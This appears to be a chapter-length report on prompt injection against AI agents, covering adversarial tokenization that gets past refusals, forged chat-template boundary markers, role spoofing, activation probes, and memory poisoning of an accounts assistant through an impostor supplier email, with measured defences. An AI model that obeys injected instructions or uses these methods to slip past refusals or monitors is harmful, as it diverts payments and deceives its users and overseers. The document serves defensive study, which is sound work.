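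*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses the word "tokenization" as an example. The tokenizer for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, splits it into "token" and "ization". But "iza" and "tion" are also in the vocabulary, so "token", "iza" and "tion" spell the same word. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so even a short sentence has many.

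A model sees almost only canonical splits in training, but it can usually understand other splits of the same text. Geh and colleagues tested three small open models on 15 multiple-choice questions, splitting the questions in ways that were increasingly far from the canonical one. The models' accuracy fell gradually as that distance grew.

### When the filter and the model split text differently

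A classifier that screens messages is a separate model from the one it protects, usually with its own tokenizer and vocabulary. If a sender alters the spelling of a word, the classifier's tokenizer may split it into fragments that the classifier never learned to associate with attacks, while the protected model still recognises the word. The TokenBreak attacks exploited this difference.

A company could choose a filter that shares the main model's tokenizer. Both would then receive the same tokens, but the filter, as the smaller model, would still understand less. Running the filter on the text the software will tokenize, after any program has stripped out formatting, is also worthwhile because then at least the characters match.

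### Unusual splits of the same text

Geh and colleagues also tried harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse these requests when they are split into tokens the canonical way, but the models did not always refuse when the same requests were split differently. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers more useful to the person making the request. On one standard set of requests, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.023 with canonical splits to 0.275 with splits chosen to get past the refusal. The text of each request stayed the same, so someone reading a log of the text would not see that the split had changed.

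To do this directly, an attacker has to give the model token numbers instead of text. A service that accepts only text and tokenizes it itself prevents this, because its tokenizer always produces the canonical split. Only people who run an open model on their own machines or call a service that accepts token numbers can choose the split. A company that hosts a model should therefore check whether its serving software accepts token numbers, and from whom.

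Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tried to make the model itself less sensitive to how text is split into tokens. Their method, consistency training, gives a frozen copy of the model a prompt in its canonical split, gives the model being trained the same prompt in unusual splits, and penalises any difference in behaviour. On OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, this cut the success rate of splitting attacks using 200 harmful requests from 40% to 2%. The training prompts had to include harmful requests, because training on harmless prompts alone cut the rate only to 31.5%.

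The researchers examined OLMo with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). One probe, which distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, recognised all the harmful requests in their canonical form but only 31.7% of them under attack. The accuracy of a second probe, which identified the topic of a request, dropped much less, from 76.2% to 58.7%. The attack therefore left much of the model's information about the topic intact while suppressing the signal that normally leads to a refusal. After consistency training, the harmfulness probe recognised 92.1% of the attacked requests.

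The training made the models less accurate. OLMo lost 3.9 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, 3.3 on school mathematics and 4.6 on following precise instructions. Two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b, each lost about 22 points on following instructions. The training also raised the success rate of a different attack on OLMo, which adds text to the request, from 65.5% to 81.6%. A variant that compares the models' internal states instead of their outputs avoided that side effect but lowered gemma's mathematics score by 54 points. Wolf and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests, not resistance to injection. A company whose service takes only text has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

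### How text becomes a message boundary

An outsider who can only send text can still try to forge a message boundary, so this problem matters more to an ordinary company.

In most current models, the chat template marks the start and end of each message with reserved tokens. Each of these tokens has its own number in the vocabulary and appears in training only at real message boundaries. The role name after the start marker, such as "user" or "tool", is often an ordinary word.

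A reserved token also has a written form, usually a short label in brackets, so that developers can refer to it in the template, which is a text file. The tokenizer looks for these labels before it splits the rest of the text. Often, the software pastes the email into the template and then tokenizes the combined text. If the email contains the label for a boundary marker, the tokenizer replaces it with the reserved token, and the model receives a boundary identical to a real one. Anyone who reads the email or the audit log sees only an odd-looking label.

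This part of prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, because certain characters in the pasted text have a special meaning. Web developers handle similar problems by escaping the special characters, which means replacing them with harmless equivalents. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether this also protects prompts. Handlebars, a widely used program for filling in templates, by default escapes characters that have a special meaning in web pages. This breaks up markers that use angle brackets, but leaves intact those made of a role name and a colon, or of a heading.

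GPT-4o mini, an older small model, abandoned its task in 68% of trials without Handlebars' escaping and 54% with it. The improvement came from the markers that the escaping broke up, so the protection depends on which punctuation a model's developers chose for their markers. The Handlebars documentation contains no warning about this. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack with or without the escaping.

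### What a reserved token is worth to an attacker

A forged marker might deceive a model because of how it looks, or because the tokenizer turns it into a reserved token. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (September 2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues separated these effects by giving agents a tool result that contained an injected instruction between forged markers. The tokenizer converted the markers to reserved tokens in one version and converted each marker to several ordinary tokens in the other. The text was byte-for-byte identical in both versions, and only the token IDs that reached the model differed.

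Splitting the markers also makes the sequence 7 to 33 tokens longer, which alone might change the model's behaviour. The researchers therefore created a control that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result to add the same number of tokens. The control attacks succeeded almost exactly as often as the originals, so the added length had little effect. The difference in success rate between the control and the version with split markers shows how much the reserved tokens contribute.

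On three of the four model families, Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points when the model received ordinary tokens instead of reserved ones. When the injection told the Llama agent to use a harmful tool, the rate fell from 97.8% to 39.7%, below the 51.6% for the same instruction with the roles written in plain words. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to treat a reserved token as the start of a new message that may contain instructions. They compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to hold a conversation. Each model favoured the reserved tokens more after tuning, which supports their explanation.

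Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a fall of 8 points for harmful tool use and close to zero for attacks that tried to steal data. When the researchers switched off the reasoning that Qwen normally writes out before it acts, the 8-point fall grew to 50 points. With ordinary tokens, the model apparently had to work out from the text that a new message had begun, and its reasoning led it to the wrong answer. Another team had earlier found no effect on this model. Zhan and colleagues explain that the other team measured the probability of the attacker's chosen action, which was already above 99% and could hardly rise further.

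The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks over many steps. It was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1, which the researchers ran only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, had a gap of 12.4 points, far smaller than in the first test.

Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models and provides software that developers commonly use to host them. Its tokenizers have a setting that encodes special tokens in a text as ordinary ones. The setting covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file labels as special, and many files don't label the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. The setting missed at least one such marker in 33 of those configurations, which cover 255 of the models.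 The accounts assistant receives supplier mail as tool results, so even if its administrator switched on this recommended setting, the model could still read markers in that mail as special tokens.

Even blocking every reserved token would not have stopped a persistent attacker in these tests. Zhan and colleagues blocked them all and then searched for substitute markers that still worked. On the four models, the best substitutes came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the original success rates. Blocking had been far more effective against a small set of substitutes that the researchers had fixed in advance.

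### A guarantee at the tokenizer

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026), also from September, examined the same weakness and proposed a complete fix. It audited 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded models. By default, all of them would turn some text in a user's message into a reserved token. With the usual setting switched on, 56.6% still would. The proportion was 84.7% for Qwen models and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

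The fix, nameless tokenization, gives the template and the messages separate routes to the model. The template code writes reserved tokens directly as numbers. The email and all other text go through a copy of the tokenizer without the table that links reserved tokens to their written names, so message text can't produce a reserved token, whatever it contains. As with a parameterised query, the guarantee comes from how the program works, so nobody has to recognise the attack. In a check of 16,415 variations on the markers, 27.3% produced a reserved token without any defence, 5.1% with the usual setting, and none with nameless tokenization.

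The new tokenizer gives exactly the same tokens as the old one for ordinary messages. A filter that deletes markers damages any message that legitimately contains them, such as a technician's report that quotes a log. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact the markers in such text. The models were right 59.9% of the time with nameless tokenization and 2.2% of the time when a filter had deleted the markers.

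The guarantee covers the tokens a model receives, but the model may still obey the injected instruction. Yang and colleagues tested this by placing an instruction to print a particular code after various kinds of forged boundary. The table gives averages for five open models, except for the forged tool result, which needs tool messages that only two of the models have.

| What comes before the injected instruction | Attack success, standard tokenizer | Attack success, nameless tokenization |
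|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled imitation of a marker | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |

The large improvement for forged tool results came almost entirely from one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Forged user messages succeeded nearly as often as before, and misspelled markers, which never become reserved tokens, worked equally well with either tokenizer. A filter that deleted the genuine markers did somewhat better against forged user messages, at 74.6%, because it removed the markers' text as well as their reserved tokens, but it left misspelled markers in place.

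Forged system messages became more successful after the fix. On Llama-3.1-8B, their success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that without the reserved tokens, the forged text stays inside the message the model is currently answering. Under the standard tokenizer, the forgery created a separate system message, which several models tended to ignore. The same attack became less successful on Qwen-3.8-27B, so a company that adopts the fix should test its own model before and after instead of relying on the average.

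Zhan and colleagues found that reserved tokens contributed most of an attack's success on three model families, but in the table they add only 7 points to a forged user message. The difference is probably because Yang and colleagues' models were already easy to mislead. Their system message only described the task, and an injection with no markers worked 62.5% of the time. When the researchers added a warning to treat the user's message as data, plain injections almost never worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, but forged user messages still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Nameless tokenization reduced those rates to 50.0% and 23.3%. The fix therefore helped most on models that otherwise resisted injections, as a company's model should.

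The warning stopped almost all the attacks on Gemma-4-31B, including most forged messages, but almost none of those on GPT-OSS-20B.

Yang and colleagues also tested a model trained with ASIDE, which rotates the vectors of data tokens. With either tokenizer, none of the attacks they tried succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. But the model scored 74.7% on ordinary tasks, compared with 86.1% for the same base model without ASIDE. Nameless tokenization gives narrower protection, but it needs no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy, so there is a good case for making it the default, as the researchers recommend.

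### How models infer who is speaking

The misspelled markers worked because models do not rely on reserved tokens alone to tell where a message came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds. They call the resulting mistakes role confusion, where a role is the supposed source of a message, such as the user or a tool.

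To measure this, the researchers needed a probe that detected only the effect of the markers. A probe trained on normal conversations could learn the difference in style between users' messages and tool results instead. So they took passages of ordinary web text and put each one between the markers for five roles in turn. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only what the markers did to the model's activations.

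They then gave four open models genuine user messages between the markers for a tool result. Although the probe should have classified this text as tool output, it gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The writing style had affected the activations in the same way as a user marker, and its effect was stronger than that of the actual tool markers.

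This confusion predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected request registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% when it registered most strongly. In another experiment, the researchers gave models text that imitated their own reasoning. When they removed the style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Because the argument stayed the same, this is better evidence than the correlation that style causes the problem.

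Edelman, Edelman and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026) that layout matters too. Role spoofing is their term for an injection that impersonates the user. In principle, a model can identify the source of any message by finding the latest genuine reserved token and reading the role name after it. They proved that a two-layer network could do this. But in normal training data, a message's style, layout and reserved tokens all indicate the same source. A model that relies on style or on anything resembling a marker will still be right nearly every time, until an attacker makes these cues conflict.

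The researchers tested the cues separately by asking models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content but no fake markers, and others had fake markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about the misleading content but often wrong about the fake markers. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence about any one model, but they show that models differ in the cues they use.

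Training a model to ignore either misleading content or fake markers did little to protect it against the other. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on each. Both copies correctly answered all new examples of the kind they had trained on. The copy trained on fake markers was wrong every time about misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content was wrong every time about fake markers in Qwen's own format, and right 36.2% of the time about other formats. A model trained to do very well on familiar injections could therefore still be vulnerable to injections that use a different cue.

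### Role spoofing against commercial models

Edelman and colleagues also tested commercial models as agents, using injections that combined fake markers with convincing content. To see whether a model would treat a fake user like a real one, they measured how often it carried out a harmful task when the actual user asked for it, and how often it did so when the same request appeared in a tool result. A ratio of 100% means the model obeyed the impersonator as often as the user. The figures are for AgentDojo's office tasks.

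| Model | Ratio of injection to control | Obeyed the injection | Obeyed the real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

A high ratio doesn't mean a high attack success rate. Opus 5 has the highest ratio even though it carried out fewer than a third of the injected requests, because it also refused most of them when they came from the user. The researchers don't believe it is more likely to obey an impersonator than the user, since the excess over 100% is within the margin of error. In a simpler test, where the injected tasks were of the same kind as the user's own, injections succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

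The test conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers could put any text except real reserved tokens into a tool result, and the software did not escape any characters. AgentDojo's standard format does escape some characters. With that format, the attack had a ratio of 86.6% against GPT-5.4 but did not work on Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The way a company's software formats an email can therefore block a particular attack, but the attacker may find another that works with that format.

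Opus 5 did much worse in these tests than in Anthropic's browser test, but Edelman and colleagues concentrated on one attack method and gave it favourable conditions. They also tested models that their developers have since replaced. Newer models may do better, especially if developers have trained them on this kind of attack, though the experiments with Qwen suggest that such training may not help against other kinds.

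The studies disagree about which cue matters most, partly because they varied different ones. Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the tokens. Ye and colleagues kept the real markers and changed the style, while Edelman and colleagues studied style and layout separately and then together. All these cues can give an injected instruction authority, but how much each one contributes varies by model. Nameless tokenization guarantees that an attacker can't use reserved tokens, but it can't stop an email from sounding like the clerk or being laid out like a conversation.

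### Detecting role confusion from the model's activations

The software that runs a model assembles the token sequence, so it has a record of which tokens came from a tool, and an attacker cannot forge that record. Edelman and colleagues compared it with what a probe found in the model's activations. If the record shows that a passage came from an email, but the activations resemble those for a user's message, the model has probably misidentified the source, and the software can raise an alarm before the model acts.

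They trained their probes on artificial conversations, with genuine markers around messages made of random tokens. The messages had no meaning or style, so the probes could learn only from the structure. On two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes detected more than 99% of the successful role-spoofing attacks without a false alarm. They did better than probes trained on real examples of injections and probes based on Ye and colleagues' method, which used single messages instead of conversations.

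The researchers also tried asking the model where each passage came from. That worked until the injection included an instruction to give a false answer. Detection then fell from 100% to zero on Gemma and to 25% on Qwen, while the probes still caught every case. Asking the model also takes far more computing power than a probe, which reuses activations the model has already produced.

The test produced no false alarms in about 2,150 clean conversations, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700. That would be a nuisance for a company that processes a million items. The researchers had also prepared the attacks in advance. Given how adaptive attacks fared against other detectors, an attacker who could practise against the probe would probably do better.

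A probe needs access to the model's activations. A company that hosts an open model can add a probe itself, but one that rents a model depends on the provider. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic, one such provider, has described using probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only confusion about roles. The email about Hallam Paper's bank account is a tool result presented as coming from a supplier, not from the clerk, and the model can represent it correctly as a tool result throughout. The probe would then detect nothing, and the assistant might still change the account because it treats suppliers as entitled to request the change.

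## How can an injected instruction outlast the text that carried it?

Suppose the impostor's email reaches the accounts assistant when the company owes Hallam Paper nothing. The assistant drafts no payment, but it saves a note that Hallam has a new bank account, and the clerk closes the conversation. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives from Hallam, and the clerk asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant looks up its note and drafts a payment to the impostor.

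In memory poisoning, an injected instruction outlasts the text that carried it because the software saves the instruction and uses it in later tasks. To prevent this, a company has to know where its software keeps material from one task to the next, and who can put material there.

### Four kinds of state

The current context contains the email itself and lasts as long as the conversation. A long conversation can exceed what the model can read at once, so many agents summarize the older part and continue from the summary. The summary can preserve an instruction from the email after the software has dropped the email itself. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that the prompts for these summaries typically don't tell the model to separate trusted material from untrusted. Anyone whose words are in the context can therefore influence the summary.

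Cached computations last as long as the operator chooses to keep them, and they too reflect everyone's text, including the impostor's.

Saved memory lasts until a person or a program deletes it. The model usually writes it, and Dash and colleagues describe four ways this happens. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, or follow a standing policy in its system prompt to save whatever seems useful. Its software may turn a summary into a permanent record when the context fills up or the conversation ends. Some agents save a finished task as a reusable procedure. An outsider's text can affect all four, and a poisoned procedure is especially dangerous because the agent follows it step by step.

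Files can stay for years in a document store that the assistant searches for relevant passages. If the company archives its mail there, anyone who can email the company can add text to the store, and the model doesn't have to save anything.

### Writing, storing, retrieving and acting

In the Hallam example, the model writes the note, and the memory system stores it, perhaps after rewording it or merging it with other notes about Hallam. When the clerk mentions Hallam three weeks later, the software retrieves the note and adds it to the new context, and the model acts on it. The impostor had to act only once, before the model wrote the note.

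A filter on the clerk's new message would find nothing wrong, because the message is an ordinary request to pay an invoice. A filter on retrieved memories would check the note, but the note just states an account number and looks like any genuine one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. The agent has put the outsider's claim into its own words, so neither the wording nor the apparent author shows where the claim came from.

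Content filters also do badly at screening what the assistant tries to save. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports on a system that screened every new memory in four stages. The screen caught 83% of ordinary indirect injections but refused none of 360 poisoned memories. Dash and colleagues tried four existing injection defences on memory attacks. The best, a judge built on a 70-billion-parameter model, detected 84% of the attacks that contained an explicit instruction or a similar telltale pattern, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting the judge to memory attacks didn't improve it.

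A poisoned entry may also do nothing for a while. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured separately whether an agent stored an injected instruction and whether it acted on it. He put a malicious policy document in a document store, let an agent read it and save what it found, and in a later session asked the agent to draft an email. GPT-5.4 never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs, but it hardly sent any email because the request was only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the model to send it, the attacker received a copy in all 20 runs. A company that finds a strange instruction in its assistant's memory therefore can't assume it is harmless because nothing has happened yet.

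### MemoryDojo

Most injection benchmarks stop at the end of one conversation, so they miss anything that happens later. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed injections through 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo. They ran the tasks one after another, each in a fresh context, and carried forward only the agent's memory and the state of its tools. In most runs, they added one injection to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again.

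The researchers checked whether any recognisable form of the injection entered memory, in what share of later sessions the software retrieved it, and how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted. They reported the last result as task-level reach, the share of later sessions in which the unwanted act occurs, and sequence-level reach, the share of sequences in which it occurs at least once.

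Some invented numbers show how these measures can differ. Suppose three sequences contain 17 later sessions in total. The software retrieves the poisoned entry in 10 of those sessions, and the agent commits the unwanted act in 5, all in the same sequence. The retrieval rate is 10 out of 17 (59%), task-level reach is 5 out of 17 (29%), and sequence-level reach is 1 out of 3 (33%). If the five acts had been spread over all three sequences, task-level reach would still be 29%, but sequence-level reach would be 100%. For payments, sequence-level reach arguably matters more, since one diverted payment may be all the attacker wants.

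The table covers 93 sequences in which all the tasks were of one kind. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, with each of five open-source memory systems. Each cell gives the figure for a plain injection, then the figure for one whose wording an automated attacker had improved by trial and error.

| Memory system | Injection stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Task-level reach | Sequence-level reach |
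|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9%; 97.9% | 89.8%; 93.4% | 21.0%; 44.0% | 45.7%; 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4%; 100% | 33.4%; 30.6% | 7.8%; 9.3% | 24.7%; 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9%; 95.7% | 64.9%; 72.2% | 15.3%; 46.3% | 16.7%; 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8%; 77.4% | 56.7%; 71.7% | 7.9%; 21.0% | 14.5%; 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9%; 98.9% | 86.2%; 92.8% | 20.4%; 29.8% | 38.7%; 66.7% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every injection, so most of the difference between them arose later. A-MEM searches whole notes about past sessions and usually retrieved the injection. Graphiti stores a full record of each session but returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the stored record contained the injection word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. Mem0 stored fewer injections, possibly because it extracts facts from a session and discards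 the rest.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also found in *Zombie Agents* that condensing helps. Their attacks succeeded about 77% of the time against agents that kept a raw history, and between about 3% and 15% of the time against agents that condensed their experience into lessons. This protection is a side effect of condensing, and some injections still became lessons.

The improved injections against Graphiti made the agent misbehave in only 4.3% of the sessions in which they arrived, but they took effect in at least one later session in 30.1% of sequences. A conventional test would have measured only the first rate. Each sequence included several later sessions, which gave the injections more opportunities to take effect, but so does a company's daily use of an assistant.

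An agent with an empty memory is easier to poison than one that has been working for months. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and mixed different kinds of task, the injection had more entries to compete with, and task-level reach fell to 5.3% or less on every system and to zero on Letta. Sequence-level reach on Memora was still 45.2%, because the sequences were long and a single unwanted act was enough for a sequence to count.

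These results don't give a company a simple ranking of products, because the researchers ran each system with its own retrieval settings and the order changed somewhat with the model. Still, Graphiti had the lowest task-level reach on all four models tested. Its resistance didn't seem to make it less useful for office work, since agents using it completed 81% of their tasks during the improved attacks, more than with any other system. However, it was weaker than A-MEM and Memora at answering questions about the old conversations.

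### Advertisers and the memory of real assistants

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant product preferences in the memories of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The links typically sat behind a button that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

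The companies were legitimate businesses, and one of them sold security products. Some of the prompts concerned health or financial advice. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to get a website into the memory of AI systems.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any assistant's recommendations changed as a result. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Its account of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Dash and colleagues list the report among real-world incidents of memory poisoning, which is fair if attempts count as incidents. Microsoft's researchers looked only at links sent by email,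 so the number 31 is not an estimate of how common the practice is.

The attempts do show one way memory poisoning can avoid the role confusion that forged messages depend on. When the user clicks the button, the advertiser's words arrive in the user's own message. The model correctly identifies them as coming through the user's channel, and the software has no record that anyone else wrote them.

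### Defences at each step

A company can try to stop a poisoned entry when the agent writes it, when the software retrieves it, or when the agent is about to act on it.

The simplest way to control what enters an agent's memory is to let the agent save less. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model runs a search. Attackers got their instruction into memory in 67% of tests on Hermes and 34% on OpenClaw. Where they succeeded, the instruction affected a later session 65% of the time on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. However, an agent that saves less also keeps less of what its users would like it to remember.

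In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared checking records when they are written with checking them when they are retrieved, using 1,227 test cases and ten models. In some cases, the attacker planted one openly harmful record. In others, the attacker spread the harm over several records that each looked innocent, or planted a record that had no effect until a particular situation arose, such as preparing a monthly report. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

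| Defence | One harmful record | Several innocent-looking records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Weighting by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combined checks at both steps | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The check before saving works well when the harm is visible in a single record. It works less well when an attack is spread across several records, because it examines each one alone but the model later reads them together. Weighting by source helped mainly with these scattered attacks, which usually fail if the software leaves out one of the pieces. The combined defence lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. Gao and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better against all these defences.

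A better filter on incoming mail or a check before saving has no effect on a note the assistant has already saved. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested a safety reminder placed before and after the user's request. It told the agent not to save rules from outside sources, or disclose information because of a saved rule, unless the user explicitly confirmed. On Claude Code, running with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, the reminder cut the share of malicious PDFs that got a rule into memory from 83.3% to 6.7%. For plain text, the share fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%.

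Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made little or no difference. The agent carried out the rule in a later session 96.7% of the time both with and without the reminder. On OpenClaw the rate went from 97.8% to 96.7%. The later request contained no injected text, so the part of the reminder about outside sources did not apply, and the model mostly did not follow the part about confirmation. A company that improves its filters should therefore also review or clear the memories its assistant saved before the change.

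Leong compared defences on nine open models that had all stored the malicious policy. Two of the defences filtered the user's message, which never contained the instruction. Two checked each document as it came out of the store, using a small classifier and a small judge, and one added security rules to the system prompt. On the seven models whose results he could reproduce, the attack succeeded every time against all five defences. Larger models recognised the document as malicious when he used them as judges, which suggests that the document checks failed mainly because the checkers were too small.

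The sixth defence removed the tool that reads saved memories, and attack success on those seven models fell to zero. But an agent that can't read its memory gets little benefit from having one. The defence was also incomplete. In a separate test, three hosted models that could no longer read the saved instruction went back to the document store, found the original document and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Leong's store held only three documents, so nearly every search returned the malicious one. This would happen less often in a store of a million documents, but a company that cleans up a poisoned memory still has to remove the document or email it came from.

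### Provenance and approval

Judging notes by their content has limits, so a company can instead have its software record where each note came from and use that record to decide what the assistant may do with the note. The software, rather than the model, must attach the record and carry it over whenever the model rewrites or merges notes, because the model's wording will not preserve it.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this on a task very close to the accounts assistant's. Six current models each worked through 60 simulated sessions of office administration for invented companies, with requests to pay invoices and send reports. Genuine suppliers and attackers both emailed new payment details, and the attackers planted 150 items per model over five runs. In one condition, the software kept no record of sources. In another, it labelled each memory as trusted or untrusted and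 showed the label to the model. In the last, it also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not trigger a payment until the user confirmed it.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels shown | Attack success, labels enforced | Harmless requests completed without asking, no defence | Harmless requests completed without asking, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
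| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it used the trusted one. When only an untrusted note was available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it, Terra did in 145 of 214 cases, and Llama did in 347 of 349. A company whose model respects trust labels may get nearly all the protection without enforcing them, but it would have to test the model to find out, and test again each time it changes models.

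With enforcement, every model completed 86% of harmless requests without asking the user. Most of the rest needed one question, after which the software saved the answer as the user's own statement and did not ask again. With labels alone, the models often asked more questions than they did with enforcement. The software could merge a user's statement with an untrusted note on the same subject and give the merged note the lower level of trust. The models then treated the user's statement as unreliable and asked for it again. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved this.

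An undefended model can appear safe because it saves very little from outside documents, but it then also misses genuine information. Haiku 5.5 was hard to poison for this reason, and it saved only three of eight genuine supplier accounts. GPT-6 Luna saved none of them.

The enforced version relies on the user's judgement. Motwani's simulated user approved one in ten bad requests, and these approvals account for all the successful attacks on Llama. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attack success rose to 15% on Llama and 4% on Terra. A clerk who confirms a new account number by rereading the email that supplied it has not verified the number. The planted messages were also simple and did not adapt to the defence, so the attack figures are minimums.

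The assistant could ask for approval earlier, before saving a note. The clerk would then see the email and the proposed note together, and could recognise a mistake more easily than three weeks later. But the clerk would have to approve every preference and mailbox change, including many that the assistant will never use, and people who approve things all day stop reading them. Asking only about notes that could affect money or confidential data would reduce the number of requests.

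Labels also have to be accurate. Motwani assumed that attackers could not reach the user's own messages, but the buttons that Microsoft found let them do so. A system that trusts whatever the user submits would save an advertiser's claim as the user's preference. Software can treat text from a clicked link as untrusted only if it records where the text came from.

Using provenance to rank memories, rather than to restrict what they can do, can keep needed information from the model. In *Utility Under Attack*, a strong preference for trusted memories pushed every untrusted one out of the results. The memories containing the answers were untrusted, so none reached the model across 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. The paper suggests reserving part of the context for each kind of source, but has not tested this.

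Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four memory defences on long harmless conversations and found no loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four together used 4.5% more tokens. One defence, which asked a model to judge each memory at retrieval, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. These errors did not measurably lower accuracy, presumably because the agent often didn't need the missing memory. Bhowmik's provenance check never blocked anything because every message in his data came from the user, so Motwani's figures are a better guide to what an office would lose by checking provenance.

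### Expiry, deletion and separate memories

Expiry limits how long a poisoned note remains available to the model. Motwani's software deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions, which removed genuine details along with planted ones. For between 1% and 7% of harmless requests, the model lacked a detail it needed, either because the note had expired or because the model had never saved it. The right period depends on the work, so if Hallam sends one invoice a month, a note that expires in a week will protect the company from the impostor but will also be gone before Hallam's next invoice.

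Companies shouldn't expect ordinary use to make a poisoned note harmless. Huang and colleagues gave agents up to five ordinary tasks between the poisoning and the test. The success rate of one kind of attack on Claude Code fell from 86.7% to 50.0%, but the rates for several others hardly changed. In MemoryDojo's longest sequences, task-level reach fell over time on four of the memory systems, while Letta's stayed at around 15%.

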